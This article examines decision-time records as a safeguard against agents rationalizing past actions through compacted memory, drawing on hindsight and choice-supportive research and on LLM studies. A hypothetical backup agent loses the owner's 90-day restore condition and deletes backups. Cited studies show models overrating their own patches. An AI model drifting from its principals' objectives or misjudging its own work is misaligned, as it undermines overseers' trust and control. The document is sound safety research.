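# Decision-Time Records and Post-Hoc Rationales as Safeguards Against Rationalization in Agent Memory

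## What are a decision-time record, a post-hoc rationale and rationalization drift?

A decision-time record is an entry that an AI agent writes before it acts, or at least before it knows the outcome. The entry states the objective, the options, the reasons and the uncertainty, and nobody edits it afterwards. A post-hoc rationale is an explanation that the agent writes after making a decision, often when it already knows the outcome.

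The difference matters most for persistent agents, which are AI systems that store memory from one task or session and act on it in later ones. Such an agent can do something, explain it afterwards, save the explanation, and weeks later treat it as evidence of what it originally intended. Over many rounds, its stated reasons, standards or objective may shift to make its past actions look right. "Rationalization drift" is a label for this gradual shift. Decision-time records are a proposed safeguard because they let the agent, or a person checking its work, compare the later account with what the agent wrote before it had an action to justify.

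### How a persistent agent works

A current AI agent is a program built around a large language model. The program sends text to the model, which returns text. If the reply requests a tool, for example to read a file or run a command, the program carries out the request, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. Anthropic's guide *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines an agent simply as a model using tools in a loop.

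The model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, normally stay fixed while the agent works, so they don't record what happens from one day to the next. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (Lam, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore calls these agents "fundamentally stateless" unless developers add a memory mechanism. On each call, the model can take past events into account only if they are in the text it receives.

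That text is the context, and its maximum length is the context window. Engineers measure both in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) lists what accumulates in the context during a task: the developer's standing instructions, the user's messages, the results of tool calls, and the model's earlier replies. So the context contains both the agent's own statements about what it is doing and evidence from outside.

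When a long job outgrows an agent's context window, the usual solution is compaction, which replaces the working history with a shorter summary so that the agent can continue. In the service that Anthropic's *Compaction* documents, this happens by default at 150,000 tokens. The service instructs the model to summarize its own transcript, including the state of the work, next steps and "learnings". On later calls, the service drops everything before the summary.

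The full transcript often survives in storage, but the agent rarely works from it because summarizing it again is expensive and slow. Tirmazi and colleagues calculate that writing a fresh 100,000-token summary from 800,000 tokens of history would cost $13 and take about 26 minutes with Claude Fable 5, and the agent would have to do this for every query. Deployed agents instead keep the existing summary and include it in the input to the next compaction. After three compactions, the account of the first day's work may have been rewritten three times.

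Some compaction methods only select, keeping certain messages or tool results unchanged and deleting the rest. Others generate new text. Selection can lose a reason but cannot add one that nobody gave, while a generated summary can contain phrases that appeared nowhere in the history. Tirmazi and colleagues classify OpenAI's coding agent Codex and Google's Gemini CLI as relying on generated summaries, and Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code as combining generation with selection.

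Choosing what to keep can also distort a record. Anthropic's developer documentation describes a technique that clears old tool results from the context but keeps the record that the calls took place. This saves space, and agents can usually fetch the results again. But if a file has changed since the agent first read it, the agent will get the new contents and may mistake them for the ones it acted on.

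Compaction lets an agent continue through one long session, but the agent needs memory files to carry information into the next. OpenClaw is a personal agent program, and its documentation page *Memory overview* states that "The model only remembers what gets saved to disk". OpenClaw keeps lasting facts and standing decisions in MEMORY.md, which it loads at the start of a session, and daily notes in dated files. Just before compaction, it prompts the agent to save anything important. A scheduled background process later moves selected material from the daily notes into MEMORY.md, merging or replacing entries. Claude Code has a similar feature, which Anthropic describes as notes that Claude writes to itself. The program loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of these notes into the conversation.

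For such an agent the past is therefore mainly text, much of which it may have written itself. Some of the text comes from elsewhere, such as a user's message or the date on a file. An agent can also have access to a fuller history. The hosted system in Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* keeps an append-only log of events outside the context window, and the agent can go back to the moments before a particular action, but it has to retrieve them. A model that starts a new session from a summary has no memory to check the summary against, whereas a person who finds an old diary entry has at least some memory, however poor. Many agents also switch between models, so a different model may have written the notes.

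### An example: the backup agent

Suppose an agent looks after a small company's files. The owner tells it to cut storage costs by 20% while keeping every file from the past 90 days restorable. On 3 March the agent stops backing up folders that nobody has opened for a year. Costs fall and nobody complains. In June the agent's working history outgrows the context window and is condensed into a new summary, which gives the objective as "keep storage lean".

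The two entries might look like this.

| Decision-time record, 3 March, before the change | Post-hoc rationale, 10 June, in a summary |
|---|---|
| Objective: cut storage costs by 20%. Every file from the past 90 days must stay restorable. | Objective: keep storage lean. |
| Choice: stop backing up folders that nobody has opened for a year. Expected saving 22%. | Stopped backing up folders that nobody used. |
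| Rejected: move older backups to cheaper storage. Safer, but expected saving only 12%. | Unused folders were the obvious place to cut. |
| Not known: whether any program still writes new files into these folders. | No complaints since, so nobody needed the backups. |

The right-hand column omits the 90-day condition and the open question, though nothing in it looks alarming and a busy colleague might have written it. An office scanner or an accounting program can keep saving files to a folder that nobody opens. If that happened here, the March decision left recent files without a backup. Three months without a complaint do not rule this out, because people tend to discover a missing backup when they need to restore something.

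The definitions depend on timing. If the agent had written the left-hand entry an hour after the change, before anyone could see the effects, it would still count as a decision-time record, though a weaker one, because the agent would already have had a choice to defend. The entry would no longer qualify if the agent had gone back in June and deleted the last line. An agent that learns something new should add a separate dated entry and leave the old one unchanged.

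People often explain their past actions accurately, so a post-hoc rationale need not be false. Rationalization is a narrower idea, which philosophers define by what produces the explanation. In *Rationalization in Moral and Philosophical Thought*, Schwitzgebel and Ellis (2016) say it occurs when a factor with little bearing on the truth, such as self-interest, leads a person to favour a conclusion and then biases the search for reasons. An earlier draft definition on a philosophy blog, *a theory of rationalization* (2015), requires that the real causes of the belief differ greatly from the grounds the person offers. Neither definition depends on when the explanation is given. The June summary could be honest, and an agent could in principle rationalize in March by settling on the cheapest option and then writing a record to justify it.

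### The four steps of drift

Drift, where it happens, needs only four ordinary steps.

1. The agent acts. It stops the backups.
2. It explains the act, in a reply to the owner, a report at the end of the task or a compaction summary.
3. It stores the explanation, in the summary it will work from or in a memory file.
4. It later reads the explanation as evidence of its aims. In September the owner asks for further savings. The agent finds "keep storage lean" in its notes and deletes all backups older than 30 days.

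The September act breaks the owner's original condition outright but is fully consistent with the notes. The agent will write an explanation for this act too, and the four steps will repeat from a lower standard.

Developers often build the explaining step into their tools. The default compaction instructions in one tool from the software company Coder list "Key decisions made and their rationale" among the things a summary must include, which helps whoever continues the work understand the reasons for earlier choices. By the time the summary is written, though, the agent has already made those choices and may know the results. The model can copy the reasons if the history states them clearly, but the instruction requires a rationale even when the history contains none, and the model can then compose a plausible one.

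A mistake is hard to catch once it is in the store. *What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026) notes that an error by the summarizing model becomes a permanent part of memory, and *Beyond Compaction* (2026) adds that nobody can detect such an error from the compacted context alone. The June summary, for example, gives no sign that the 90-day condition was dropped. How much is lost this way has to be measured, but it depends partly on where the information is stored. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) reports that an agent's goal and progress survive compaction when the agent can reread them in its files, but a rule that exists only in the context disappears if the summary omits it. The 90-day condition could be lost this way if the owner mentioned it only in conversation.

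Storing self-explanations can also help an agent. Lam and colleagues describe Reflexion, a 2023 method in which an agent that receives a failure signal from a task writes an explanation of its error and keeps it for the next attempt. The backup agent received no such signal, and it could interpret the absence of complaints as approval.

The product documentation shows that agents write explanations after the fact, store them and reload them later. Empirical evidence is needed to establish whether the explanations lean in the agent's favour, and whether the agent gives them enough weight in later sessions to change what it does. No study appears to have tested the whole safeguard on an agent running for months.

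### What the label covers

"Rationalization drift" is a descriptive label, not an established technical term. Researchers on agent memory have named several related problems. Lam and colleagues use "semantic drift" for facts distorted by repeated summarizing, and "procedural drift" for poor ways of working that an agent reinforces over time. Zahn and Chana (2026), in *Facts as First-Class Objects*, use "goal drift" for the loss of project constraints under repeated compaction. Other writers use "goal drift" more broadly for any movement of an agent's behaviour away from the objective it received, and this sense is more useful here.

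Rationalization drift differs from all of these in having a direction. Plain forgetting would drop conditions the agent had respected as readily as ones it had broken, whereas rationalization drift would mostly drop or soften the conditions that made past acts look bad. A single case is not enough to tell the two apart, because "Keep storage lean" may just be a long instruction that a model shortened to three words. Evidence of a direction would have to come from many summaries, some written after acts that met the objective and some after acts that did not.

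### Three things that can change afterwards

An agent may approve of a past decision because it misremembers what it believed, because it now evaluates the options differently, or because its objective has changed. These often occur together, but each can occur alone.

The first case is false memory. In June the owner asks whether any program was still writing to the dropped folders, and the agent wrongly replies that it ruled this out in March. The agent may still rank the options as it always did and quote the owner's objective word for word. The closest human counterpart is hindsight bias, in which people who know that an event happened judge it to have been more predictable than they did beforehand.

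In a changed evaluation, the agent remembers the facts correctly, including its hesitation and the 90-day condition. But it now rates the cheaper storage tier as a poor idea and dropping the backups as clearly better, although it has learned nothing new about either. Psychologists call it choice-supportive bias when people remember or rate an option more favourably because they chose it. The term covers both false memories, such as misremembering an option's merits, and changed evaluations, such as rating the option higher now than before.

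An agent whose objective has changed may still remember its doubts and regard the March decision as a close call, but it now works towards something else. A summary that lost half a sentence can cause this without any self-justification.

A decision-time record helps with each of these differently. It is direct evidence against a false memory, at least about what the agent wrote at the time. It can show that an evaluation has changed, but not whether the change was a mistake. If the price of the cheaper tier doubled in April, for example, the agent should rate that tier lower. The objective belongs to the owner, who may change it at any time, so the March wording holds unless she gave a later instruction. Correcting one of the three also does not correct the others. The backup agent could reread its March entry, admit that it never checked for active programs, and go on deleting backups because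 its notes still give the aim as keeping storage lean.

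## How do people's memories and evaluations of a decision change afterwards?

Psychologists have studied how people misremember their earlier judgments and change their evaluations of options. People looking back on a decision usually know both that they made it and how it turned out. Hindsight experiments isolate the effect of knowing the outcome, often by using events in which the participants played no part, while choice experiments isolate the effect of having chosen, before there is an outcome.

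This evidence supports one premise of the argument for decision-time records, that people's later accounts of a decision are biased in a predictable direction, often without their noticing. It is a reason to look for the same bias in AI agents, but it does not show that they have it.

### Hindsight bias

The classic experiments are in Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in 2003). Fischhoff gave students in Israel a passage of about 150 words on an event they were unlikely to know. One passage described the war that began in 1814 between British forces and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and listed four ways it might have ended. One group read only this. Four other groups also read a final sentence stating how the war ended, with a different ending for each group. All the students then used the passage to estimate the probability of each ending.

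| Ending of the war | Average estimate by students who read no ending | Average estimate by students who read that this ending happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate, no peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

The British won, so three of the four groups had read a false ending, but their estimates still rose. Fischhoff repeated the procedure with other students and other events, including a near-riot in Atlanta and two clinical cases, which produced 24 comparisons like the four in the table. The estimate was higher in all 24, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

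The ending also changed which facts seemed important. The passage mentioned that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses, and students rated the relevance of this fact on a seven-point scale. The average rating was 4.3 among those who read no ending, 5.8 among those who read of a British victory, and 4.1 among those who read of a Gurkha victory. So people who explain a decision after seeing the result may give different reasons, as well as a different probability, from those they would have given beforehand.

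People can be right to raise an estimate after learning the outcome, because the outcome can teach them something about the situation. In Fischhoff's second experiment, another 80 students therefore read the passages with an ending and had to answer as they would have without knowing it. Their estimates were still 9.2 points too high on average, which was not reliably better than the 10.8 points in the first experiment. In a third experiment, 94 students had to guess the answers of other students who did not know the ending, and the error was 8.7 points. The students either did not notice how the ending had affected their judgment or could not undo the effect.

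Those students were imagining a judgment they had never made. Fischhoff and Beyth (1974), in *I Knew It Would Happen*, tested memory for real forecasts, using President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972. Before each trip, they asked students for the probability of 15 possible events, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao, without mentioning that a memory test would follow. Between two weeks and several months later, they asked the same students to write down the probabilities they had given. Students who could not remember had to write what they would have said at the time. Finally, they marked which events they thought had happened.

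About three-quarters of the students remembered giving higher probabilities than they really had to events they believed had happened. The effect was weaker for events they believed had not happened, where 57% remembered giving lower probabilities, which is not reliably more than half. Based on Fischhoff and Beyth's fitted lines, a student who had given an event a 50% chance typically remembered giving it about 73% if they thought it had happened and about 39% if they thought it had not.

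For events that they believed had happened, 84% of the students showed the bias after a gap of months, compared with 67% after two weeks. The difference falls just short of statistical significance, and the groups differed in other ways, so it is only weak evidence that the bias grows with time. Students who had made no forecasts and had to say what they would have predicted showed much the same pattern, so writing down a forecast gave little visible protection to people who could not look at it again.

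Misremembering a forecast can stop people learning from a surprise. Fischhoff and Beyth describe a forecaster who gives an event a 30% chance, sees it happen and later remembers having said 50%. The forecaster may resolve to prepare for any event with a 50% chance, and will then be unprepared for the next event they give a 30% chance.

*Hindsight Bias* (Roese and Vohs, 2012), a review of the field, counts more than 800 papers on the subject. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 95 studies and found an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary. An effect of this size is clear in a group's average, but many people who know the outcome still give lower estimates than many people who do not.

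Direct attempts to repeat Fischhoff's second experiment have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a page in a catalogue of replications, lists one success and two failures. In the successful replication, Chen and colleagues (2021) found an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations in 890 people. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias: A Preregistered Replication Study*, found no significant difference among 431 people in Brazil. Their combined effect across all comparisons was 0.12, but the printed confidence interval, 0.07 to 0.37, is not centred on that number and may contain a misprint. The other failure, by Pinto (2024), also concerns depressive symptoms and reports its null result in almost the same words, so the two may not be independent. Given the wider literature, hindsight bias is probably real, but not every group will necessarily show the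 9 or 10 points that Fischhoff found.

### How researchers measure the shift

Fischhoff and Beyth used what psychologists now call the memory design. Each person makes a judgment, learns the answer and then tries to recall the original judgment. Fischhoff's second experiment used the hypothetical design, in which people who know the answer say what they would have judged without it, and researchers compare them with a separate group who really do not know. The calculations are simple:

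- Memory design: shift = remembered judgment − original judgment.
- Hypothetical design: shift = average judgment of those who know the outcome − average judgment of those who do not.

*Looking Backward and Forward on Hindsight Bias* (Bernstein, Aßfalg and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the memory and hypothetical designs with a question about piano keys. In the memory design, a woman guesses that a standard piano has 50 keys, learns that it has 88 and later recalls her guess as 80. Her memory has moved 30 of a possible 38 keys towards the truth. In the hypothetical design, she learns the number first and claims she would have guessed 80, although people who do not know the answer guess about 50.

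People misremember their guesses through ordinary forgetting, so a wrong memory alone does not show hindsight bias. Researchers therefore include control questions whose answers they never reveal. On these questions, the errors tend to be random, with some remembered guesses closer to the correct answer than the original guess and some further from it. Hindsight bias is present if remembered guesses shift systematically towards the correct answer on the questions where people have learned it.

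The memory design works only if the original judgment is recorded somewhere other than the person's memory. For an agent, a decision-time record could preserve it. Without one, a reviewer could use only the hypothetical design, which can show that accounts are biased on average but not how far a particular account has shifted from the original judgment.

### What changes, and why

Roese and Vohs divide hindsight bias into three levels. Suppose a human administrator had made the March decision in the backup example, and some accounting files then went missing. The administrator might say any of these things:

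- "I said in March that this could happen." If the administrator said no such thing, this is memory distortion, a false recollection of an earlier judgment.
- "With those folders left out, we were bound to lose something." This is a judgment of inevitability, and it concerns the world.
- "I could see it coming." This is a judgment of foreseeability, and it concerns the administrator's own ability to predict.

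Roese and Vohs order the levels from memory distortion at the bottom, through inevitability, to foreseeability at the top. They link memory distortion mainly to basic recall processes, inevitability to the search for a causal story, and foreseeability to people's feelings about their own knowledge and their wish to look good. They cite experiments by Nestler, Blank and Egloff (2010) in which the levels varied separately, but they describe the evidence for the scheme as sparse.

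The wish to look good does not always increase the bias. Several studies found less hindsight bias after bad outcomes than after good ones, while others found more. For example, Benjamin Netanyahu's supporters showed more of it than his opponents did after he lost Israel's 1999 election. One explanation from Roese and Vohs is that the effect depends on whether people had control over the outcome. People who only watched an event gain credit by claiming that they saw it coming, but people who were responsible for a failure would rather believe that nobody could have. To protect their reputation, the administrator might therefore tell one person "I warned about this" and another "there was no way to know". A dated note that nobody had checked for active programs would be evidence against both claims.

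Motives cannot fully explain the bias, because it also appears when people have no stake in the answer, as when they estimate the number of keys on a piano. According to Bernstein and colleagues, most researchers think that in the memory design the bias begins when a person fails to retrieve their original judgment. The person then rebuilds it from what they know now, which includes the answer. Someone who guessed that the Eiffel Tower was 100 metres high and then learned that it is 324 may work back from 324, stop too early and "remember" having said 200.

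Knowing the outcome can also affect which facts come to mind. In an experiment by Yopchick and Kim (2012), which Bernstein and colleagues describe, people read about a fictional battle between the Hutu and the Tutsi. Learning that the Hutu had won made their victory seem more predictable if the text mentioned their superior discipline, but not if the only extra detail was the direction they marched in. If the disciplined side lost, the bias reversed, and people thought that others would have expected the opposite result. So an outcome seems obvious in hindsight when available facts explain it, but an outcome that contradicts those facts can remain surprising.

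Learning the answer does not seem to erase the old judgment completely. Bernstein and colleagues cite studies in which hindsight bias disappeared after researchers discredited the answer they had given participants. Delay can increase or reduce the bias, which shrinks if people forget the answer faster than their original guess.

The same process may be useful for learning. *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating*, by Kreis, Hermann and colleagues (2025), summarizes an earlier finding by Groß, Kreis and colleagues (2023). People who learned the true values of some objects misremembered their earlier estimates for other objects in the same domain, but they also became better at estimating new ones. On this account, hindsight bias is partly a side effect of improving one's knowledge without keeping the old version.

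### Outcome bias

Outcome bias means judging a decision by its result, beyond what the result reveals about what the decision-maker knew or should have known. It can affect even someone who remembers the original forecast perfectly. Bernstein and colleagues list outcome bias among the names for hindsight bias, but note that some authors separate the two. The distinction is useful because hindsight bias changes how likely an event seems to have been, while outcome bias changes how good the decision seems.

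Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, tested whether the result of a decision changes how people rate it when everything else stays the same. In one of their cases, a physician goes ahead with a heart operation that could relieve a man's pain and lengthen his life but kills 8% of patients. In one version the operation succeeds, and in the other the man dies. Participants rated the physician's thinking as better when the patient lived, although both versions stated the same risk. When asked directly, most participants said that the result should not affect the rating.

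Because the case states the 8% risk, hindsight about the probability cannot easily explain the difference, so a record of the original probability would not by itself prevent outcome bias. In the backup example, the owner could read in the March entry that the risk was unknown, see that nothing had gone wrong by June and conclude that the agent had decided well. Three months without a problem are some evidence about the risk, but the agent still acted without checking.

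### What choosing does before any outcome

People may also revise their opinions of options simply because they have chosen between them. In *Postdecision Changes in the Desirability of Alternatives*, Brehm (1956) asked women to rate eight products. Each woman then chose one of two products to keep as a reward for taking part, and rated all eight again. On average, ratings of the chosen product went up and ratings of the rejected one went down, especially when the two had similar ratings at first. This procedure became known as the free-choice paradigm.

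The usual explanation came from cognitive dissonance, a theory psychologist Leon Festinger developed in the 1950s. He proposed that people feel discomfort when their thoughts or actions conflict and try to remove that discomfort. A woman who has given up a good radio for a toaster can feel better by deciding that the radio was not so good. A developer might worry that an agent would defend its past acts in a similar way.

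More than 50 years later, Chen and Risen (2010), in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, showed that the method would produce this result even if nobody's preferences changed. Their argument starts from the fact that a rating is an imprecise measure of how much someone likes a thing:

rating = underlying liking + random error.

Suppose a woman's underlying liking is 6 for the radio and 4 for the toaster, but on the first occasion she happens to rate both at 5. When she has to choose, she will probably take the radio because she likes it more. On the second occasion she makes new random errors, so her expected ratings are 6 and 4. Researchers in this tradition measure the "spread", which is the rise in the chosen item plus the fall in the rejected item:

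spread = (6 − 5) + (5 − 4) = 2.

A woman whose underlying liking favoured the toaster would choose it and show a positive spread, even though her liking had not changed. Her choice contains information about her preferences that the first ratings missed. Testing more people does not remove the problem, because the researchers sort the items into "chosen" and "rejected" according to each person's choice.

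Chen and Risen checked this by having some people rate the items twice before choosing, so the choice could not have caused any change between the two ratings. When they sorted the items by the later choice, the spread still appeared. Decades of studies without such a control therefore cannot show how much of their effect came from choosing.

Choosing may still change how people rate the options. One way to test this is to measure the spread in people who choose between the two ratings, then subtract the spread in people who choose after both. Another is to have people make a choice that cannot reflect their preferences. Sharot, Velasquez and Dolan (2010), in *Do Decisions Shape Preference?*, told participants that they were choosing between two holiday destinations that flashed up too briefly to read, but the screen showed only meaningless symbols. Participants later gave higher ratings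 to the destinations they believed they had chosen, but not to destinations that a computer had picked for them.

*Choice Changes Preferences, Not Merely Reflects Them* (Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, 2021) combined about 40 studies with designs that avoid the artefact and found an average effect of about 0.4 standard deviations. So choosing seems to change how people evaluate the options, but the older studies don't reliably show by how much. Some of the change may also begin while people are still deciding, which would make the reasons they write down at that moment less reliable.

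### Arguing for a position

Concerns about the free-choice paradigm have led some researchers to use other methods. *Influence of Self-Construal and Culture on Cognitive Dissonance* mentions these concerns and proposes a cross-cultural study using the induced-compliance paradigm. In this procedure, people act against their opinions, usually by writing an essay for the other side. Some feel free to refuse, while others believe they have to comply. Dissonance theory predicts that the people who feel free to refuse will change their opinions more, because they cannot blame the experimenter for what they did.

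*A multilab replication of the induced-compliance paradigm of cognitive dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) tested this prediction with 4,898 participants in 39 laboratories across 19 countries. It adapted a 1983 experiment in which students wrote in favour of banning alcohol on campus. Most laboratories used a tuition increase instead because most students oppose one, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance*. Some students had to write an essay supporting the increase, others could choose whether to write one, and a control group wrote about a neutral topic.

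Students who had argued for the tuition increase ended up less opposed to it than students who had written the neutral essay. Whether they had felt free to refuse made no significant difference.

Critics replied that the experiment may not have made anyone feel forced. Harmon-Jones and Harmon-Jones (2024) pointed out that students in the low-choice group rated their freedom near the middle of the scale, which might have been enough freedom to cause dissonance. Pauer and colleagues (2024), in *From the Illusion of Choice to Actual Control*, reanalysed the data using students' reported freedom instead of their group. Among students who had argued for the increase, only those who reported high freedom moved towards supporting it.

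Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024) replied for the replication team in *When Replication Fails*. They found nine earlier studies in which the low-choice group reported even more freedom than the replication's low-choice group, yet the researchers still saw support for dissonance theory. They also noted that Pauer and colleagues' result is a correlation. Students who feel strongly about tuition fees may both feel less free when they write the essay and be harder to persuade, without one causing the other. In the reanalysis, students who wrote the neutral essay also showed the opposite relationship between freedom and attitude, which dissonance theory does not obviously explain.

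The earlier evidence was weaker than the number of studies suggests. Sleegers and colleagues reviewed 104 studies, including their own, that used the essay task. The earlier studies averaged about 17 people per condition, and none had preregistered its analysis. The team calculated that a comparison of two groups needs 86 people in each to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of typical size for social psychology. Only the new replication had that many. Another commentary, *Cults, Conscripts, and College Boys*, discusses cases from outside the laboratory: military conscription, fraternity hazing and groups whose prophecies failed.

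Sleegers and colleagues note that their replication does not refute dissonance theory, but it leaves little reason to be confident about the role of free choice. The effect of writing may matter more for a safeguard against rationalization. People who argued for a position in writing became more favourable to it, even when someone else had assigned it. The comparison with a neutral essay cannot show why. They may have been reducing dissonance or may have thought of some good arguments.

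### Remembering and defending a choice

People can also misremember the options in ways that favour their choice. In *Misremembrance of Options Past*, Mather, Shafir and Johnson (2000) had people choose between two options, such as two job candidates, each with a list of good and bad features. The researchers later showed the features again and asked which option each had belonged to. People tended to assign good features to the option they had chosen and bad features to the one they had rejected. This tendency, called choice-supportive memory, also appeared among the features they assigned wrongly. To someone with such memories, the evidence seems to favour the original choice, so they need not feel that they are making excuses for it.

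The effect appears to depend on people having made the choice themselves. In *Remembering Chosen and Assigned Options* (2003), the same three researchers found that memory did not favour an option in this way if the experimenter had assigned it. When people recall a choice, the effect may depend on which option they believe they chose. Henkel and Mather (2007), in *Memory Attributions for Choices*, misled some participants about which option they had picked. Their memories then favoured the option they believed they had chosen, even when they had actually chosen the other.

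People will also give reasons for choices they never made. In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005), participants looked at pairs of photographs of women's faces and pointed to the one they found more attractive. The experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked them to explain their choice, but on some trials used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead. Participants noticed the switch at the time on only about 13% of those trials, and on no more than about a quarter even when later suspicions were included.

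On the other trials, participants explained why they preferred a face they had just rejected. Some mentioned details, such as earrings, that appeared only in the photograph they were holding and so could not have been the reason for their original choice. The researchers named this effect choice blindness. It shows that a fluent and specific explanation is weak evidence of how someone made a decision, though it does not prove that people invent their reasons when there has been no trick.

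Choosing between faces is trivial, and participants might forget the choice once they leave the laboratory. *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018) tested whether false choices about political opinions had a lasting effect. In the first experiment, 140 people stated their views on current political issues. The researchers secretly changed some answers to the opposite side and then showed people the altered answers as their own. One group only had to confirm the answers, while the other also had to give arguments for them.

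Participants corrected only about half of the altered answers. When they rated the same issues again later in the session and a week afterwards, opinions in both groups had moved towards the false answers both times. The shift was considerably larger in the group that had given arguments. A second experiment with 232 people produced the same pattern.

Of the studies described here, this one most closely follows the steps of rationalization drift. A person sees a false statement of what they previously thought, explains it and later holds an opinion closer to it. The extra effect of giving arguments is particularly relevant to an agent whose instructions require a rationale for every past decision. However, the people who accepted the altered answers may not have held strong views on those issues, and one week is short compared with the months over which an agent might reuse its notes. The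 researchers also did not show participants their original answers, so participants could check the altered ones only against their own memory.

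## Do language models favour what they have already said or done?

Language models often favour their own earlier output, at least within a single conversation. In several experiments, they became more confident in an answer, rated a piece of work more generously or moved towards an opinion because the text presented it as their own. But they also give up correct answers easily when someone disagrees.

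This evidence supports two claims in the argument for decision-time records: a model can be biased in its own favour when it later judges something it did, and rereading its earlier output can influence it. However, the experiments lasted only a few messages, and the researchers measured answers, ratings and stated opinions. None of the experiments alone shows a lasting change in a model's objective.

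### Seeing an earlier answer

Researchers can compare how a language model decides a second time with and without its first answer, because they can delete that answer from the text. Psychologists cannot easily do this with people, who usually remember their choices. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) ran the comparison on Gemma 3 12B, a small model from Google, using a four-step procedure.

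1. The model chose between two possible latitudes for a city. The researchers recorded its answer and the probability it gave to each option.
2. They showed it the question again, with its first answer either visible or replaced by "xx".
3. They told it that another model had also answered, and that this adviser was right between 50% and 100% of the time. The adviser agreed with the first answer, disagreed with it, or had its own answer blanked out. No adviser really existed.
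4. The model gave a final answer.

Gemma answered 2,000 questions in each of the 36 combinations. Across all kinds of advice, it changed its answer in an average of 32.5% of trials when its first answer was hidden and 13.1% when that answer was visible. When the adviser's answer was blank and the first answer was visible, Gemma never changed its answer.

Some of this gap is harmless. A language model picks its words partly at random, so if it gives one latitude a 60% chance and the other 40%, it will often answer differently the second time. Repeating an answer it can see removes that randomness without making the model more or less accurate.

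The effect on confidence is harder to justify. Seeing its first answer raised Gemma's confidence in that answer by about 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1. Without advice, its confidence was almost perfectly calibrated when the answer was hidden and 0.21 too high when it was visible. Yet the answer gave Gemma no new information, because it was a single letter with no reasoning attached, drawn from probabilities the model could work out again from the question. An agent's conclusion after hours of reading files is different, because it may reflect evidence that is no longer in the context.

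Kumaran and colleagues then tested a simpler explanation, that the model was copying the visible answer without reading the question. They asked it which of two numbers was even and sometimes replaced its first answer with the wrong one. It changed the planted wrong answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% for its own answer, so it was reading the question. But it still kept the wrong answer about a quarter of the time, averaged over the different kinds of advice, even though the question was trivial.

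Another possible explanation was that text in the context influences the model more than knowledge in its weights. The researchers made up some cities and listed 400 latitudes in the prompt, so that the facts and the first answer were both in the context. The effect remained. The model changed its answer in 17.2% of trials when its first answer was visible and 33.2% when it was hidden.

The effect disappeared in a third test, in which the researchers told Gemma that the first answer came from another model of similar size and unknown accuracy. Gemma changed the answer in 33.2% of trials when it was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden, which is no reliable difference. The experiments on assigned options found a similar pattern in human memory.

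Other models also changed their answers less often when those answers were visible. The difference was 16.7 percentage points for the larger Gemma 3 27B, 15.3 for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 24.5 for o1-preview, an early OpenAI model trained to reason before answering. With no advice, GPT-4o changed 35.2% of hidden answers and 0.7% of visible ones. A small DeepSeek model could not follow the advice sensibly, so the researchers did not analyse it further.

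### Giving way to contrary advice

The same experiment found a bias in the opposite direction. When the adviser disagreed and the first answer was hidden, Gemma switched in 85.0% of trials. Showing Gemma its first answer reduced the rate to 39.2%.

Advice should change a model's answer sometimes, and probability theory gives a standard for how much. If a model has confidence *c* in its first answer, and an adviser who is right with probability *a* picks the other option, then:

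new confidence = *c*(1 − *a*) / [*c*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *c*)*a*].

For example, if a model is 80% confident and an adviser who is 70% accurate disagrees, the model's confidence should fall to about 63%, and it should keep its answer. When the first answer was hidden, disagreement moved Gemma's confidence on average 2.58 times as far as the formula requires. In this example, a move that large would lower the model's confidence to about 37%, and it would switch answers. Advice that agreed with the first answer moved Gemma's confidence by close to the correct amount, 1.1 times what the formula requires.

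An adviser who is right half the time provides no information in a choice between two options, so the formula leaves confidence unchanged. But when such an adviser disagreed with Gemma, the model switched its answer more often than not if its confidence was below 77%. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that training on human ratings may teach models to defer too much, because people like models to agree with them.

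Which bias is stronger depends on the model. After an objection, GPT-4o switched almost as often when it could see its first answer (83.8%) as when it could not (87.9%), so seeing the answer made it only slightly more likely to keep it.

How a persistent agent treats its past decisions may therefore depend on whether anyone objects to them. The backup agent heard no complaints for three months, which resembles the condition without advice. If the agent behaved like Gemma, it would be overconfident in its March decision whenever it reread that decision, but might drop it at the first objection, even a poor one.

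### Rating its own work

Developers ask agents to check their own code or to say whether an action was safe. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested such judgments in ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. They define self-attribution bias as a model's tendency to rate an action as safer or more correct when the action appears to be its own.

Chat software divides a conversation into user turns and model turns. The researchers placed the same piece of work in different turns and had the model rate it. In the baseline, the user presented the work in a fresh conversation and asked for a rating. In the previous-turn format, the work appeared in the model's own earlier turn, and the user then asked for a rating. In the same-turn format, the model produced the work and rated it in one reply.

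One test used patches, small changes to a program meant to fix a fault. Each patch had passed or failed the project's tests, so the researchers knew which ratings were right. They measured discrimination with AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen good patch above a randomly chosen bad one. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Where the model's own patch appeared | AUROC |
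|---|---|
| In a user's message, in a fresh conversation | 0.99 |
| In the model's previous turn | 0.92 |
| In the same turn as the rating | 0.89 |

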